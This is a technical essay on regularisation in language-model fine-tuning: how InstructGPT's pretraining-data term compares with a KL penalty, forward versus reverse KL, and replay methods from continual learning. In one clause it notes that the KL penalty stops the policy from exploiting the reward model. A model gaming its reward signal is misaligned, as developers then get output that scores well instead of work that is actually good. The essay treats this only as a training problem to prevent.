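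The smallest model lost much more. With the example questions, its share of true and informative answers rose from 0.193 for GPT-3 to 0.524 under PPO, then fell to 0.285 under PPO-ptx. Human raters judged the small PPO-ptx model slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, the one exception to a general improvement. Their ratings are more reliable than the automatic scores, which overstated the gains of the PPO models. Ouyang and colleagues credit Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, with pointing this out in the paper's acknowledgements. Some of the apparent drop from PPO to PPO-ptx could therefore be due to an inflated PPO score.

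The pretraining term plausibly restores misconceptions because people repeat them in the kind of text it trains on. In their discussion, Ouyang and colleagues write that their method may make some undesirable behaviors more likely if the pretraining data contains them. They propose filtering toxic content out of the pretraining mix or adding synthetic instructions to it, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test either change. Earlier work they cite filtered a model's pretraining data in this way, which made its text less harmful but slightly worsened its language modeling. Filtering for toxicity would also do little to improve TruthfulQA results, since polite text can contain false beliefs about heart attacks.

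### How much the comparison isolates

The cleanest result is the difference between PPO and PPO-ptx, whose training differed by design only in the pretraining term. However, the researchers chose learning rates by human ratings, and runs without the term worked only at the lower rates, so the two final models may have had different learning rates. A lower rate should make PPO forget less, which would make the term's benefit look smaller than it was. The results table also has only one finished model for each size and method, so the variation between training runs is unknown. This matters for differences of one or two points, but not much for the gaps of 10 to 18 points on SQuADv2 and translation.

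There is less evidence that the pretraining term beats a stronger KL penalty. The researchers tested high values of β only on the small 1.3-billion-parameter model, and they compared the two methods on the same two benchmarks they had used to choose γ. The γ they chose also worked on larger models and on tests they had not tuned it on, including translation and HellaSwag, but there is no similar evidence for the finding about β.

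The InstructGPT experiments also used a single reward model, and later work suggests that the choice of reward model matters. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a sweep of β with two reward models. Overall performance dropped steeply as β shrank with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but held up better with a 70-billion-parameter one, for which the best β was also lower. The same experiments showed that tuning β could control part of the alignment tax. This is consistent with the InstructGPT finding that β could not remove all of the tax, but it means that how much a KL penalty can remove will differ between setups. Qwen's developers, who found the penalty sufficient for reading comprehension, likewise tied that finding to their reward model.

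The choice of tests may also have favored the pretraining term. The penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, of which 45.6% asked for free-form writing and 2.6% for answers based on a supplied text, the category closest to SQuADv2 and DROP. The pretraining term used data much closer to the benchmarks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a search for overlaps between the benchmarks and GPT-3's training data, in which a run of 13 shared words was roughly enough to flag an example. The search flagged more than 90% of the examples in SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC. In every overlap the researchers inspected by hand, the training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers.

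GPT-3 could not have memorized the answers from those passages, and PPO-ptx probably did not see many of the passages again, since all of InstructGPT's training used less than 2% as much data as pretraining. But SQuADv2 and DROP still favor anchoring the model to pretraining data, because they test how well it reads kinds of text that are common in that data. HellaSwag, the benchmark on which PPO-ptx surpassed GPT-3, is scored by which ending the model assigns the highest probability, which is very close to what the pretraining term optimizes. The results might have been different on a test of an ability that reward training had not taught and pretraining text seldom exercises.

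Finally, the pretraining term differs from the KL penalty in two ways, and the two sweeps don't separate them. The pretraining term uses different text, and it trains the model to predict that text well instead of agreeing with a checkpoint. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the text. To test this, they would have needed a run that penalized divergence from GPT-3 on pretraining passages, with no log-likelihood term, and they report none.

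## What the two penalties measure, and where they differ

The two penalties are easier to compare when both are written as KL divergences. The KL penalty is one by definition, and the pretraining term, like any average log-likelihood on fixed data, is equivalent to a forward KL.

### The pretraining term as a divergence

Let q(z) be the probability of a passage z in the pretraining data. For every passage, log π(z) = log q(z) − log[ q(z)/π(z) ]. Averaging over passages drawn from the data gives

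average over z of log π(z) = −H(q) − KL(q || π),

where H(q), the entropy of the data, is the average of −log q(z). Training cannot change H(q), so raising the pretraining term by one nat lowers KL(data || policy) by exactly one nat. Apart from a constant, PPO-ptx therefore maximizes

average reward − β · KL(policy || reference) − γ · KL(data || policy),

with the reward and the first divergence computed on training prompts, and the last divergence on pretraining documents.

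Nobody knows the entropy of the data, so a trainer can tell whether KL(data || policy) is rising or falling but not how large it is. If a model's loss is 3 nats per token, most of that may be unpredictability in the text that no model could remove.

The KL between two distributions over whole texts is the sum, over token positions, of the average KL between their next-token predictions given the text so far. Both anchors therefore compare the policy's predictions with a target in some set of contexts, but they differ in three respects.

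| | KL penalty | Pretraining term |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the divergence | Reverse | Forward |
| Contexts | Training prompts, plus whatever the policy has written so far | Passages from pretraining documents |
| Target | The reference model's predictions | The data |

These choices are independent, but experiments often change several at once. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual reverse penalty with a forward one, describes the result as an "anchor dataset" and compares it with InstructGPT's approach. But the method also removes the penalty from every prompt the model has not yet mastered, and on the rest it keeps only reference answers that were correct. If the method preserves more of a model's abilities, the direction, the contexts and the target could each be responsible.

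GRPO, a popular relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no value network, comes closer to changing only the direction of the KL penalty. Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient* that GRPO's KL estimator has the correct average value for reverse KL but the gradient of forward KL. Many models trained with a nominally reverse penalty have therefore had a forward one in practice, with the usual prompts and reference model.

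### Direction

To see what direction does by itself, take a single prompt and a single reference model ρ, and let the policy assign any probabilities it likes to the possible answers. With reverse KL, the policy maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y)/ρ(y) ],

subject to its probabilities summing to one. Introducing a multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

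r(y) − β log[ π(y)/ρ(y) ] − β − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into a constant Z, gives

π(y) = ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

Lambert calls this distribution the reward-tilted reference. Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

With forward KL, the penalty is β Σ ρ(y) log[ ρ(y)/π(y) ]. The same steps give

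r(y) + β ρ(y)/π(y) − λ = 0, and so π(y) = β ρ(y) / ( λ − r(y) ).

λ has to exceed the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative or infinite. Exactly one such λ makes the probabilities sum to one, and in general a computer has to search for it. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) derived this formula while studying AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, and showed that its search approximates the formula. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) proves both results in a setting meant for language models.

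The formulas can give very different answers. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to three outputs whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Output | Reference | Reward | Reverse KL, β = 1 | Forward KL, β = 1 | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.0000002 | 0.045 |
| Uncommon | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
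| Rare | 0.01 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.9996 | 0.946 |

For reverse KL at β = 1, the unnormalized values are 0.90, 0.09e ≈ 0.245 and 0.01e² ≈ 0.074, and dividing by their sum, 1.219, gives the probabilities in the table. For forward KL at β = 1, λ is about 2.021, so the probabilities are about 0.90/2.021, 0.09/1.021 and 0.01/0.021.

The rare output becomes 6 times as probable under reverse KL and 47 times as probable under forward KL. The difference follows from the two derivative conditions. Under reverse KL, r − β log(π/ρ) must be equal for all outputs, and the subtracted term grows without limit as an output's probability rises relative to the reference. At 6 times the reference probability, the rare output loses log 6 ≈ 1.8 points, nearly all of its reward. At 47 times, it would lose 3.8.

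Under forward KL, r + β ρ/π must be equal for all outputs at the optimum. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) interprets this as a reward plus a bonus for outputs that the policy gives less often than the reference does. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every bonus is 1 and the three totals are 1, 2 and 3. Probability then moves to the rare output, which lowers its bonus, and away from the common one, which raises its bonus, until all three totals are about 2.02. Because a bonus can't fall below zero, the rare output's bonus can drop by at most β, here one point, however probable that output becomes, which isn't enough to cancel a two-point reward.

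Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, and only 1% of those are the rare one. Making the rare output more probable lowers its own contribution to the penalty, but the total penalty rises because the other outputs become less probable. Halving the common output's probability adds about 0.63 nats to the penalty and raises the average reward from 0.11 to 1.02, so the change is worthwhile. Reverse KL would give the same policy a penalty of 1.48 nats, which is more than its reward, so staying at the reference would be better.

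Under forward KL, it hardly matters how rare the output was to begin with. Multiplying each π(y) by λ − r(y) and summing shows that the average reward at the optimum is λ − β, which is always more than the highest reward minus β. If the reference probability of the rare output were one in a million, with the difference going to the common output, its probability would still rise to about 0.45 under forward KL, but only to about 6 in a million under reverse KL.

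Forward KL does have an advantage for retention, as the columns for β = 0.1 show. With this weaker penalty, both policies give the rare output most of the time, but the common output keeps a probability of 4.5% under the forward penalty, compared with 2 in 10 million under the reverse penalty. As β falls, the probability of an output with a lower reward shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially under reverse KL.

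This protection is limited. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that, under a fixed KL penalty, the optimum concentrates almost entirely on one option if the best reward is far enough ahead of the next best, relative to β. For forward KL, the formula implies that the total probability of all other outputs is less than β divided by the gap between the two highest rewards. In the example with β = 0.1, that limit is 10%, and their total probability is 5.4%.

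Textbooks often describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning it settles on one peak of the target distribution, and forward KL as mass-covering, meaning it spreads over all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that these descriptions are misleading for reinforcement learning. The descriptions come from problems where the model is too simple to match its target, such as fitting one bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to represent many peaks, and either direction of KL can give an optimum with one peak or several, depending on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Under either penalty, the optimal policy also keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the reference model, so if one of two equally rewarded correct solutions is ten times as likely as the other under the reference, it stays ten times as likely under the optimal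 policy.

Maximizing the reward with a reverse penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to the reward-tilted reference. With a forward penalty, however, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the whole objective does not in general match the gradient of forward KL to any fixed distribution. Results about ordinary maximum-likelihood training therefore do not automatically carry over to reward training with a forward penalty.

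All of this assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompt. In PPO-ptx, the forward divergence applies to pretraining documents, which have no reward, while InstructGPT's penalty on customers' prompts was the reverse divergence. The figure of 0.47 therefore can't be used to estimate how much InstructGPT would favor a rare answer. On a document alone, both divergences are minimized by matching the target exactly. The choice between them matters there only if training on prompts moves the document predictions away from their target.

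### Contexts

The contexts in a KL penalty depend on the policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the divergence as an average over the states the policy reaches, which for a language model are prompts followed by the tokens written so far. If a policy stops replying in French, half-finished French replies drop out of the average, and its predictions in those contexts can deteriorate without raising the penalty. The pretraining term takes its contexts from text that people wrote, so they don't change with the policy.

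A toy model with two contexts shows how much this can matter. One context is a training prompt and the other is a pretraining document, and in each the model chooses between two words. It has two parameters, u and v, and the log-odds of the first word are

- u after the prompt, and
- 3u + v after the document.

Both parameters start at zero, so the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 in both contexts. Suppose people also use each word half the time in the document's context, so the model fits the data perfectly. Reward training then favors the first of the two words in the prompt's context.

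| u | v | First word after the prompt | KL penalty (nats) | First word after the document | KL from the data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0 |

With u = 1 and v = 0, the policy changes modestly on the prompt but much more on the document, because the document's log-odds depend three times as strongly on u. A small KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a small change elsewhere. With u = 0 and v = 1, the KL penalty is zero even though the document predictions have changed, because v doesn't affect the prompt. With u = 1 and v = −3, the document predictions are unchanged and only the behavior on the prompt is different. The data anchor doesn't limit that change, which may be why InstructGPT still needed a KL penalty to stop the policy from exploiting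 the reward model.

Both contexts depend on u, so learning the reward makes the document predictions worse. If each context had its own parameters, this forgetting wouldn't happen and there would be no reason to train on documents.

A KL penalty on the prompt can repair this damage only by holding u down, which reduces reward. A data anchor can instead lower v until the document predictions recover, while u stays where reward training has pushed it. The InstructGPT sweeps of γ and β showed a similar pattern.

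The toy model makes the data anchor look better than it would in a real network, because the toy model has a spare parameter that can completely undo the damage. A real network has billions of parameters, but it also has to make predictions in far more contexts, and adjustments that improve some predictions will worsen others. Prompts and documents also overlap in practice, since pretraining text includes question-and-answer exchanges that look much like customers' prompts. Training on that text will sometimes directly counteract training on the reward.

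### Target

The remaining difference is that one anchor trains the model to match data and the other trains it to match the checkpoint's predictions. To isolate this difference, suppose both anchors use the same contexts and the parameters have moved only a small distance, from their pretrained values θ₀ to θ₀ + δ.

A checkpoint anchor is zero at δ = 0 and positive elsewhere, so it has no slope there. To second order,

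KL(π at θ₀ || π at θ₀ + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π(y|c) ∇log π(y|c)ᵀ over contexts c and over outputs y drawn from the model. To a first approximation, δᵀFδ is the average squared change in the log-probability of the model's outputs. Even a large parameter change therefore incurs almost no penalty if it barely affects the predictions. Zhang and Ba use this approximation to analyze the stability of training with a moving reference model. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from continual learning, uses a similar quadratic penalty.

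Forward and reverse KL have the same quadratic approximation, so for small changes the penalty is almost the same in either direction. Even at u = 1 in the toy model, the prompt's reverse KL is 0.111 and its forward KL is 0.120, while the approximation gives 0.125. The two directions differ greatly in the three-output example only because the policies there are far from the reference.

For a data anchor, let L be the average of −log π over the data. Its expansion has an extra term,

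L(θ₀ + δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of L at θ₀ and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the model's predictions match the data in every context, then g = 0 and H = F. The second equality follows from the identity

−∇² log π = ∇log π ∇log πᵀ − (∇²π)/π.

When we average over outputs drawn from the model, the last term becomes the sum of ∇²π over all outputs, which is the second derivative of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so this derivative is zero and only F remains. Averaging over the data gives the same result when the data follow the model's distribution.

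If a model fits its data perfectly, a data anchor and a checkpoint anchor on the same contexts penalize small changes in the same way, and equal coefficients make them equally strong. Under these conditions, the two penalties can differ only if they are applied to different contexts.

The slope g matters because no real language model fits its data perfectly. Suppose people continue a certain sentence with "however" 70% of the time, and the pretrained model gives that word a probability of 60%. A checkpoint anchor is lowest at 60%, and a data anchor is lowest at 70%. If reward training moved the model to 65%, the checkpoint anchor would pull it back toward 60%, while the data anchor would pull it further toward 70%. The curvature can also differ, since H need not equal F when the data do not follow the model's probabilities.

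A data anchor therefore continues pretraining as well as preserving its results, whereas a checkpoint anchor preserves the checkpoint along with its mistakes. InstructGPT's HellaSwag result is consistent with this. With the pretraining term, it scored higher than GPT-3, while a model that matched GPT-3 perfectly would only have equaled its score. The result is only suggestive, because the labelers' demonstrations or the reward could also have contributed, and GPT-3 had already trained on far more text of the same kind.

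The checkpoint's mistakes can include forgetting from earlier training. If supervised fine-tuning had weakened some ability, InstructGPT's penalty for diverging from the initial policy would have preserved the weakness, while training on pretraining text could have reversed it. But pretraining text has its own errors, such as the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for.

Data also give a noisier signal than a checkpoint. When the policy is identical to the checkpoint, a checkpoint anchor produces no gradient in any context. A passage of text still produces one even if the model fits the data perfectly, because training on the passage raises the probability of the particular words it contains. These gradients cancel only when averaged over many passages, which may be why InstructGPT needed so much pretraining text per episode.

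The two kinds of target overlap. One can sample texts from the checkpoint, store them and train the policy to give them high probability, using the same training code as for a data anchor. The expected loss is then the forward KL from the checkpoint to the policy, up to a constant. Li and colleagues compute their forward penalty from stored answers of this sort, so they don't need to run the reference model during training.

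Whether forward KL preserves older behavior also depends on the target. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL with the new data as the target, and fitting that data can reduce the probability of older behavior. This can happen even though, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, one might expect a mass-covering divergence to cause little forgetting. The pretraining term uses the same divergence with old text as the target.

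### Why a stronger KL penalty may have failed in InstructGPT

Raising β to 100 times its default did not fully restore InstructGPT's reading scores, even with GPT-3 as the reference model. The analysis above suggests an explanation, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report the measurements that would confirm it.

The direction of the KL divergence is an unlikely cause. At β = 2, a policy that maximized its objective would stay close to the reference on customers' prompts, and the two directions give nearly the same penalty for small changes.

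Contexts are a better candidate. The KL penalty is approximately (β/2) δᵀF₁δ, where F₁ is the Fisher matrix for customers' prompts and the policy's answers to them. The relevant quantity for reading a passage is closer to δᵀF₂δ, where F₂ is the Fisher matrix for documents. In the toy model, F₁ is zero for changes in v, so the penalty on them stays zero even if β is 100 times larger. In a real network, few changes would have exactly no effect on the prompts, but many could have a tiny effect there and a large one on documents.

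This explains how the parameters could drift without raising the penalty much, but not what would move them. In the toy model, training on the prompt would never change v, because v has no effect there and so gets no gradient. In a real network, the Adam optimizer could move such parameters. Because Adam rescales gradients, a parameter with very little influence on the prompts can still take steps as large as any other. If a parameter has a thousandth of the usual influence on the predictions, changing it adds only about a millionth of the usual amount to the quadratic penalty. Many such steps could considerably change how the model processes documents.

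The penalty's own noise, which grows with β, could add to the drift. Zhang and Ba show that when a KL penalty is part of the reward, as it was in InstructGPT, each token's gradient includes the divergence of all the tokens after it. Over a long answer, these later divergences add a lot of randomness to the gradient. A penalty applied separately at each token would count only the divergence at that position.

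The target may also have played a part. If the policy's predictions on documents drift, a KL penalty on prompts does almost nothing to bring them back, while the gradient of the pretraining term pushes the policy toward the data wherever it has drifted. That gradient would be useful even if GPT-3 had fit its training data perfectly.

Measuring the high-β policies' divergence from GPT-3 on both customers' prompts and pretraining documents would test much of this. If the policies had drifted in the way described, the divergence would be small on the prompts and large on the documents. If it were small on both, changes in the model's predictions on ordinary text could hardly explain the drop in reading scores, and the cause would more likely be specific to the benchmarks, such as how the policy formats its answers.

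## Replay methods from continual learning

Continual learning studies how to train a network on one task after another without it forgetting the earlier ones. Well before InstructGPT, researchers in this field had anchored networks to old data and to an old copy of the network. They had also combined the two by training a network to match its old predictions on old data, a combination that Ouyang and colleagues did not report.

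Forgetting in these experiments can be nearly total. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object, two at a time. A network trained on all ten together classified 92.2% of the test images correctly. When the pairs were learned in sequence, with no safeguard against forgetting, accuracy was 19.6%, about what a network would score by recognizing only the last pair.

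### Six methods and their losses

In the formulas below, L_new is the loss on the new task, π is the network being trained, and ρ is a frozen copy of that network from before training on the new task. For a classifier, x is an input such as an image and y is its label. For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token.

Experience replay keeps a memory M of old examples and mixes them into the training batches. In effect, it minimizes

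L_new + λ · average over (x, y) in M of [ −log π(y|x) ].

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use the same kind of memory as a constraint. Their method minimizes L_new on condition that the loss on each old task's memory does not rise above its value before the new task. At every step it computes the gradient g of the new loss and the gradient gₖ of the loss on each memory. If g · gₖ ≥ 0 for every k, a small step that lowers the new loss should not raise any old one, and the method takes it. Otherwise it replaces g with the nearest vector that satisfies all the inequalities. With a single old task, that vector is

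g − [ (g · g₁) / (g₁ · g₁) ] g₁.

Suppose the new task's gradient is g = (1, −2) and the old task's is g₁ = (0, 1). Their dot product is −2, so following g would damage the old task. Gradient episodic memory steps along (1, 0) instead, which leaves the second parameter unchanged. PPO-ptx adds γg₁ to g. With γ = 1 the sum is (1, −1), which still harms the old task. With γ = 3 it is (1, 1), which improves the old task but makes the new one worse.

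Elastic weight consolidation, from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), compares parameters and ignores outputs. Its usual form is

L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θ* holds the parameters after the old task and Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix on the old data. This is the quadratic approximation to a checkpoint anchor, without the off-diagonal entries. The penalty slows learning in the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, as the review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) explains. Once the trainer has computed F, the method needs no old data.

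Learning without forgetting doesn't need old data either. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, run the old network on the new task's images, record its predictions for the old task's labels, and train the new network to reproduce them:

L_new + λ · average over new inputs x of [ −Σ_y ρ′(y|x) log π′(y|x) ].

The primes mark softened probabilities. The method computes them by taking the square root of each original probability and rescaling the results to sum to one, which gives small probabilities more weight. Apart from a constant, the added term is the forward KL from the old network's softened predictions to the new network's.

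Dark experience replay, the method that Buzzega and colleagues propose, matches old outputs on old inputs. The memory stores each input with the network's logits z, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. With h(x) for the current logits, the loss is

L_new + α · average over (x, z) in M of ‖z − h(x)‖².

Dark Experience Replay (DER) trains the network to match logits it stored earlier in training. Its loss is derived from the forward KL between old and new predictions, with the KL replaced by a squared distance between logits. The stored logits come from many points in training, so the target is a series of past networks rather than one checkpoint. A variant called DER++ also trains on the stored labels, as in experience replay.

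Generative replay, which *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017) proposed, dispenses with stored examples. A generator produces imitations of the old task's inputs, and a second network, the solver, supplies the answers, as *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) describes. The loss has the same form as in experience replay,

L_new + λ · average over generated x of [ −log π(ŷ|x) ],

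where ŷ is the old solver's answer.

### Where the two anchors fit

All of these methods except elastic weight consolidation act on the model's outputs. They differ in which inputs they use to measure those outputs and which target they compare the outputs with.

| | Target: correct labels | Target: the old network's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Ordinary training on the new task, with no anchor | Learning without forgetting; KL penalty |
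| Old data or a substitute | Experience replay; gradient episodic memory; pretraining term | Dark experience replay; generative replay; KL on replay data |

The pretraining term in PPO-ptx is experience replay with a very large memory. The label for each stretch of text is the token that follows it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato warn that training directly on a small memory leads to overfitting it, but there is little risk of this when the memory is GPT-3's entire training set.

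The KL penalty resembles learning without forgetting, since both compare the network with an earlier version of itself on new inputs. Besides the direction of the divergence, they differ in two ways. First, the penalty's contexts include answers the policy has just generated, whereas learning without forgetting uses a fixed set of images. Second, Li and Hoiem give the new task its own output layer, so a network could fit the new labels perfectly without changing its old outputs. In reward training, the penalty applies to the same answers that the reward is supposed to change, so strengthening the penalty directly reduces reward.

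In 2016, researchers already disagreed about whether inputs from a new task are enough to preserve old behavior. Li and Hoiem concede that images for a new task may sample the old task's domain poorly, and they treat joint training on old and new data as an upper bound for their method. They still found that their method preserved old performance well. A-LTM is a nearly identical method, but its developers concluded that keeping the old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started with a network trained on a large dataset and added small tasks, while the A-LTM experiments went from small datasets to large ones. Reward training of a language model is closer to Li and Hoiem's case, which is some reason to expect a KL penalty to preserve much of the model's old behavior.

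Later comparisons favored replaying old data. In tests by Buzzega and colleagues, plain experience replay consistently beat more elaborate methods, and dark experience replay and DER++ did better still in most settings. Elastic weight consolidation was far behind, and learning without forgetting did even worse on average. Buzzega and colleagues suspect that estimates of which weights matter become unreliable as training continues, as one would expect of a quadratic approximation far from its starting point. They credit the advantage of old outputs over labels to the extra information in the outputs, such as how much a particular handwritten 2 looks like a 3.

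Lopez-Paz and Ranzato reject a checkpoint target because a network that must reproduce its old predictions cannot get better at old tasks. Their own method allows such improvement and sometimes produces it. On twenty tasks of recognizing digits rotated by different angles, with one pass through the data, it averaged 86% accuracy, against 55% for elastic weight consolidation and 53% with no safeguard against forgetting. Its accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 5 points after it had moved on to later ones, while elastic weight consolidation's fell by 19.

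These were small classifiers, and some of the tasks had little in common. One standard test scrambles the pixels differently for each task, so the new images are nearly useless for checking behavior on the old ones. Customers' prompts and pretraining documents are much more alike than the images from two of those tasks.

### Labels against full predictions in a language model

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compared the two cells in the bottom row of the grid directly. They fine-tuned language models on new text with the loss

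L_new + λ L_replay,

where L_replay was one of two things. It was either the ordinary next-token loss on replay text, as in PPO-ptx, or the forward KL between the old and new models' full next-token predictions on that text, which is KL on replay data. Everything else could stay the same, so the comparison separates the target from the contexts in a way that the InstructGPT sweeps did not.

They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, making several passes and stopping when the loss on held-out mathematics began to rise. The replay term had weight λ = 10, and its batches were a quarter the size of the mathematics batches. They used a low learning rate, 10⁻⁵, to minimize forgetting in every run.

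With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but became worse at predicting web text. Replay with a KL loss led to the least forgetting, and replay with the next-token loss led to only slightly more. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, led to less learning and more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that limiting how much a model changes does not always help it retain what it learned before. Each result comes from a single run, so the small gap between the two kinds of replay is not strong evidence that KL is better.

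The replay text could also come from the model itself. Before fine-tuning, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model and sampled text from it, starting each sequence with only a marker for the corpus. With the KL loss, this text worked as well as real web pages. This method is generative replay in which one network is both generator and solver, since a language model can generate text as well as predict it.

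Self-generated text is text sampled from the checkpoint, so the next-token loss on it equals the forward KL in expectation, up to a constant. Marek and colleagues prove this in one line:

KL(ρ || π) = average over x of [ log ρ(x) − log π(x) ],

where x is text from the old model ρ and training cannot change log ρ(x).

The remaining difference is noise. Suppose the old model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the new model assigns the same probabilities. KL then produces no gradient. The gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the log-odds of the first word is −0.4 when that word is sampled and +0.6 when the other is. These average to zero, because 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, but no single sample gives zero. Marek and colleagues attribute KL's better results on self-generated text to this extra noise in the next-token gradient, combined with small batches.

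A developer with plenty of compute could therefore match KL with the next-token loss by using more replay text per step. KL needs less text but requires running the frozen model on it. Storing the old predictions, as dark experience replay does, would avoid that, but a language model's full prediction for each token is tens of thousands of numbers.

### When the replay text does not match

The choice of target matters much more when the replay text is unlike the model's training data. Marek and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a billion-parameter model from Meta, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

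Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data, so the pretraining data of OLMo 3, an open model, served as a substitute. Penalizing KL on this text almost eliminated the forgetting. Training on the same text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Marek and colleagues suggest that this may be because the next-token loss trains the model to fit OLMo's data as another new distribution, while KL only penalizes changes in its predictions. The second-order comparison of the two penalties supports this explanation, since only the next-token loss has a nonzero gradient at the starting checkpoint. KL will preserve the model's behavior on the substitute data even when the substitute is quite poor.

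The experiment also can't rule out a mismatch caused by instruction tuning, after which the model's predictions may no longer have matched any pretraining corpus, including Llama's own. If so, even Llama's own data would have helped less than one might hope. Both mismatches were less likely for InstructGPT, because OpenAI replayed GPT-3's own training text and had already mixed some of it into supervised fine-tuning.

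Self-generated text avoids the mismatch, but it is not obvious how to get a representative sample from a model tuned to answer questions. Such a model usually learns to write replies but not users' questions, so a trainer would need prompts that cover everything the model knows. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama with only the marker that begins a document, and it produced text that looked like pretraining data. The first three samples were the title of a clinical trial, an account of the origins of Cinderella and the start of a Python program. KL on such text preserved the benchmark scores as well as KL on OLMo's data did.

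Text sampled this way rarely shows abilities that the model largely lost during pretraining before the text was sampled, or behavior that depends on prompts the model rarely writes for itself. The Verilog experiment tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but it did not test whether the model still followed instructions or refused harmful requests. Documents about clinical trials would seldom exercise either behavior.

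These results matter most to developers who build on someone else's open model. If they add a PPO-ptx-style term using whatever web text is available, they may teach the model a new corpus instead of protecting it from forgetting the old one. KL on the same text looks safer, but the evidence for this is one experiment on one model of modest size, and it used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

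### How much old text is enough

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used eight pretraining examples per episode, so nearly nine-tenths of its training sequences were replay. Supervised fine-tuning can need far less replay. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) concludes that making 1% of the fine-tuning mixture pretraining data largely prevents forgetting.

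They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on text from twelve domains, including scientific papers, company emails and mathematics problems. The fine-tuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and the share of replayed text was 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%. In each of the 1,500 runs, they took the model when its loss on held-out text from the new domain was lowest, and measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on pretraining text.

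A single formula fitted each domain closely, with an average error of about 0.5%:

loss after = loss before + A · D^b / [ (1 + Bp) N ]^a + E.

D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of replayed text. A, B, E, a and b are positive constants that depend on the domain. Larger models forget less, while more fine-tuning data increases forgetting because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit. Replay appears only in the factor 1 + Bp, so it reduces forgetting as much as multiplying the model's size by that factor would.

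A small p has a large effect because B is in the hundreds or thousands. The fitted constants also show that the benefit is uneven.

| New domain | Factor on model size at 1% replay | Reduction in forgetting at 1% | Reduction in forgetting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 3.9 | 2.0 times | 4.3 times |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 6.4 | 4.0 times | 12 times |
| Mathematics problems | 92 | 28 times | 93 times |

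The reductions apply to the middle term of the formula, the part that depends on the new data. For the smallest model, fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of scientific papers, that term is about 0.62 nats per token without replay and 0.16 with 1% replay. For the largest model, it is 0.05 without replay and 0.01 with 1% replay. The claim that 1% replay prevents forgetting is therefore roughly right for large models and domains far from the pretraining data, but for small models 5% would still be noticeably better.

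The constant E, about 0.05 nats in most domains, remains even with heavy replay. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the benefit of that low rate, even if the model trains only on pretraining text.

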